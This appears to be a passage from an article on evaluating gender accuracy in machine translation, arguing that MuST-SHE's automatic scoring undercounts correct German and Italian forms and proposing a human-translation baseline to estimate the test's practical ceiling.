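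The German MuST-SHE scores show signs of a similar problem. The best system of 2024 produced 261 of the 349 annotated words, but its accuracy figures fit 288 matches. About 27 words therefore seem to have been counted as both right and wrong, probably because German articles such as *die* and *der* often appear elsewhere in the same sentence. If the system used the right form in all of those cases, its accuracy was about 92 per cent, not the published 83.

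Rescigno and colleagues annotated TowerLLM's Italian output by hand and found few gender errors where the English gave a cue, which also suggests that the automatic scores are too low. Text-only systems can only guess on ambiguous cases, so the idea of a ceiling does not apply to them there.

None of these scores comes from the strongest current models, which may do considerably better on unambiguous cases. To estimate how much systems could still improve, researchers could have a second person translate the test sentences independently, then score that translation with the same software. A system that matched the human score would have reached the practical limit of the test, even if that score was only 90 per cent.
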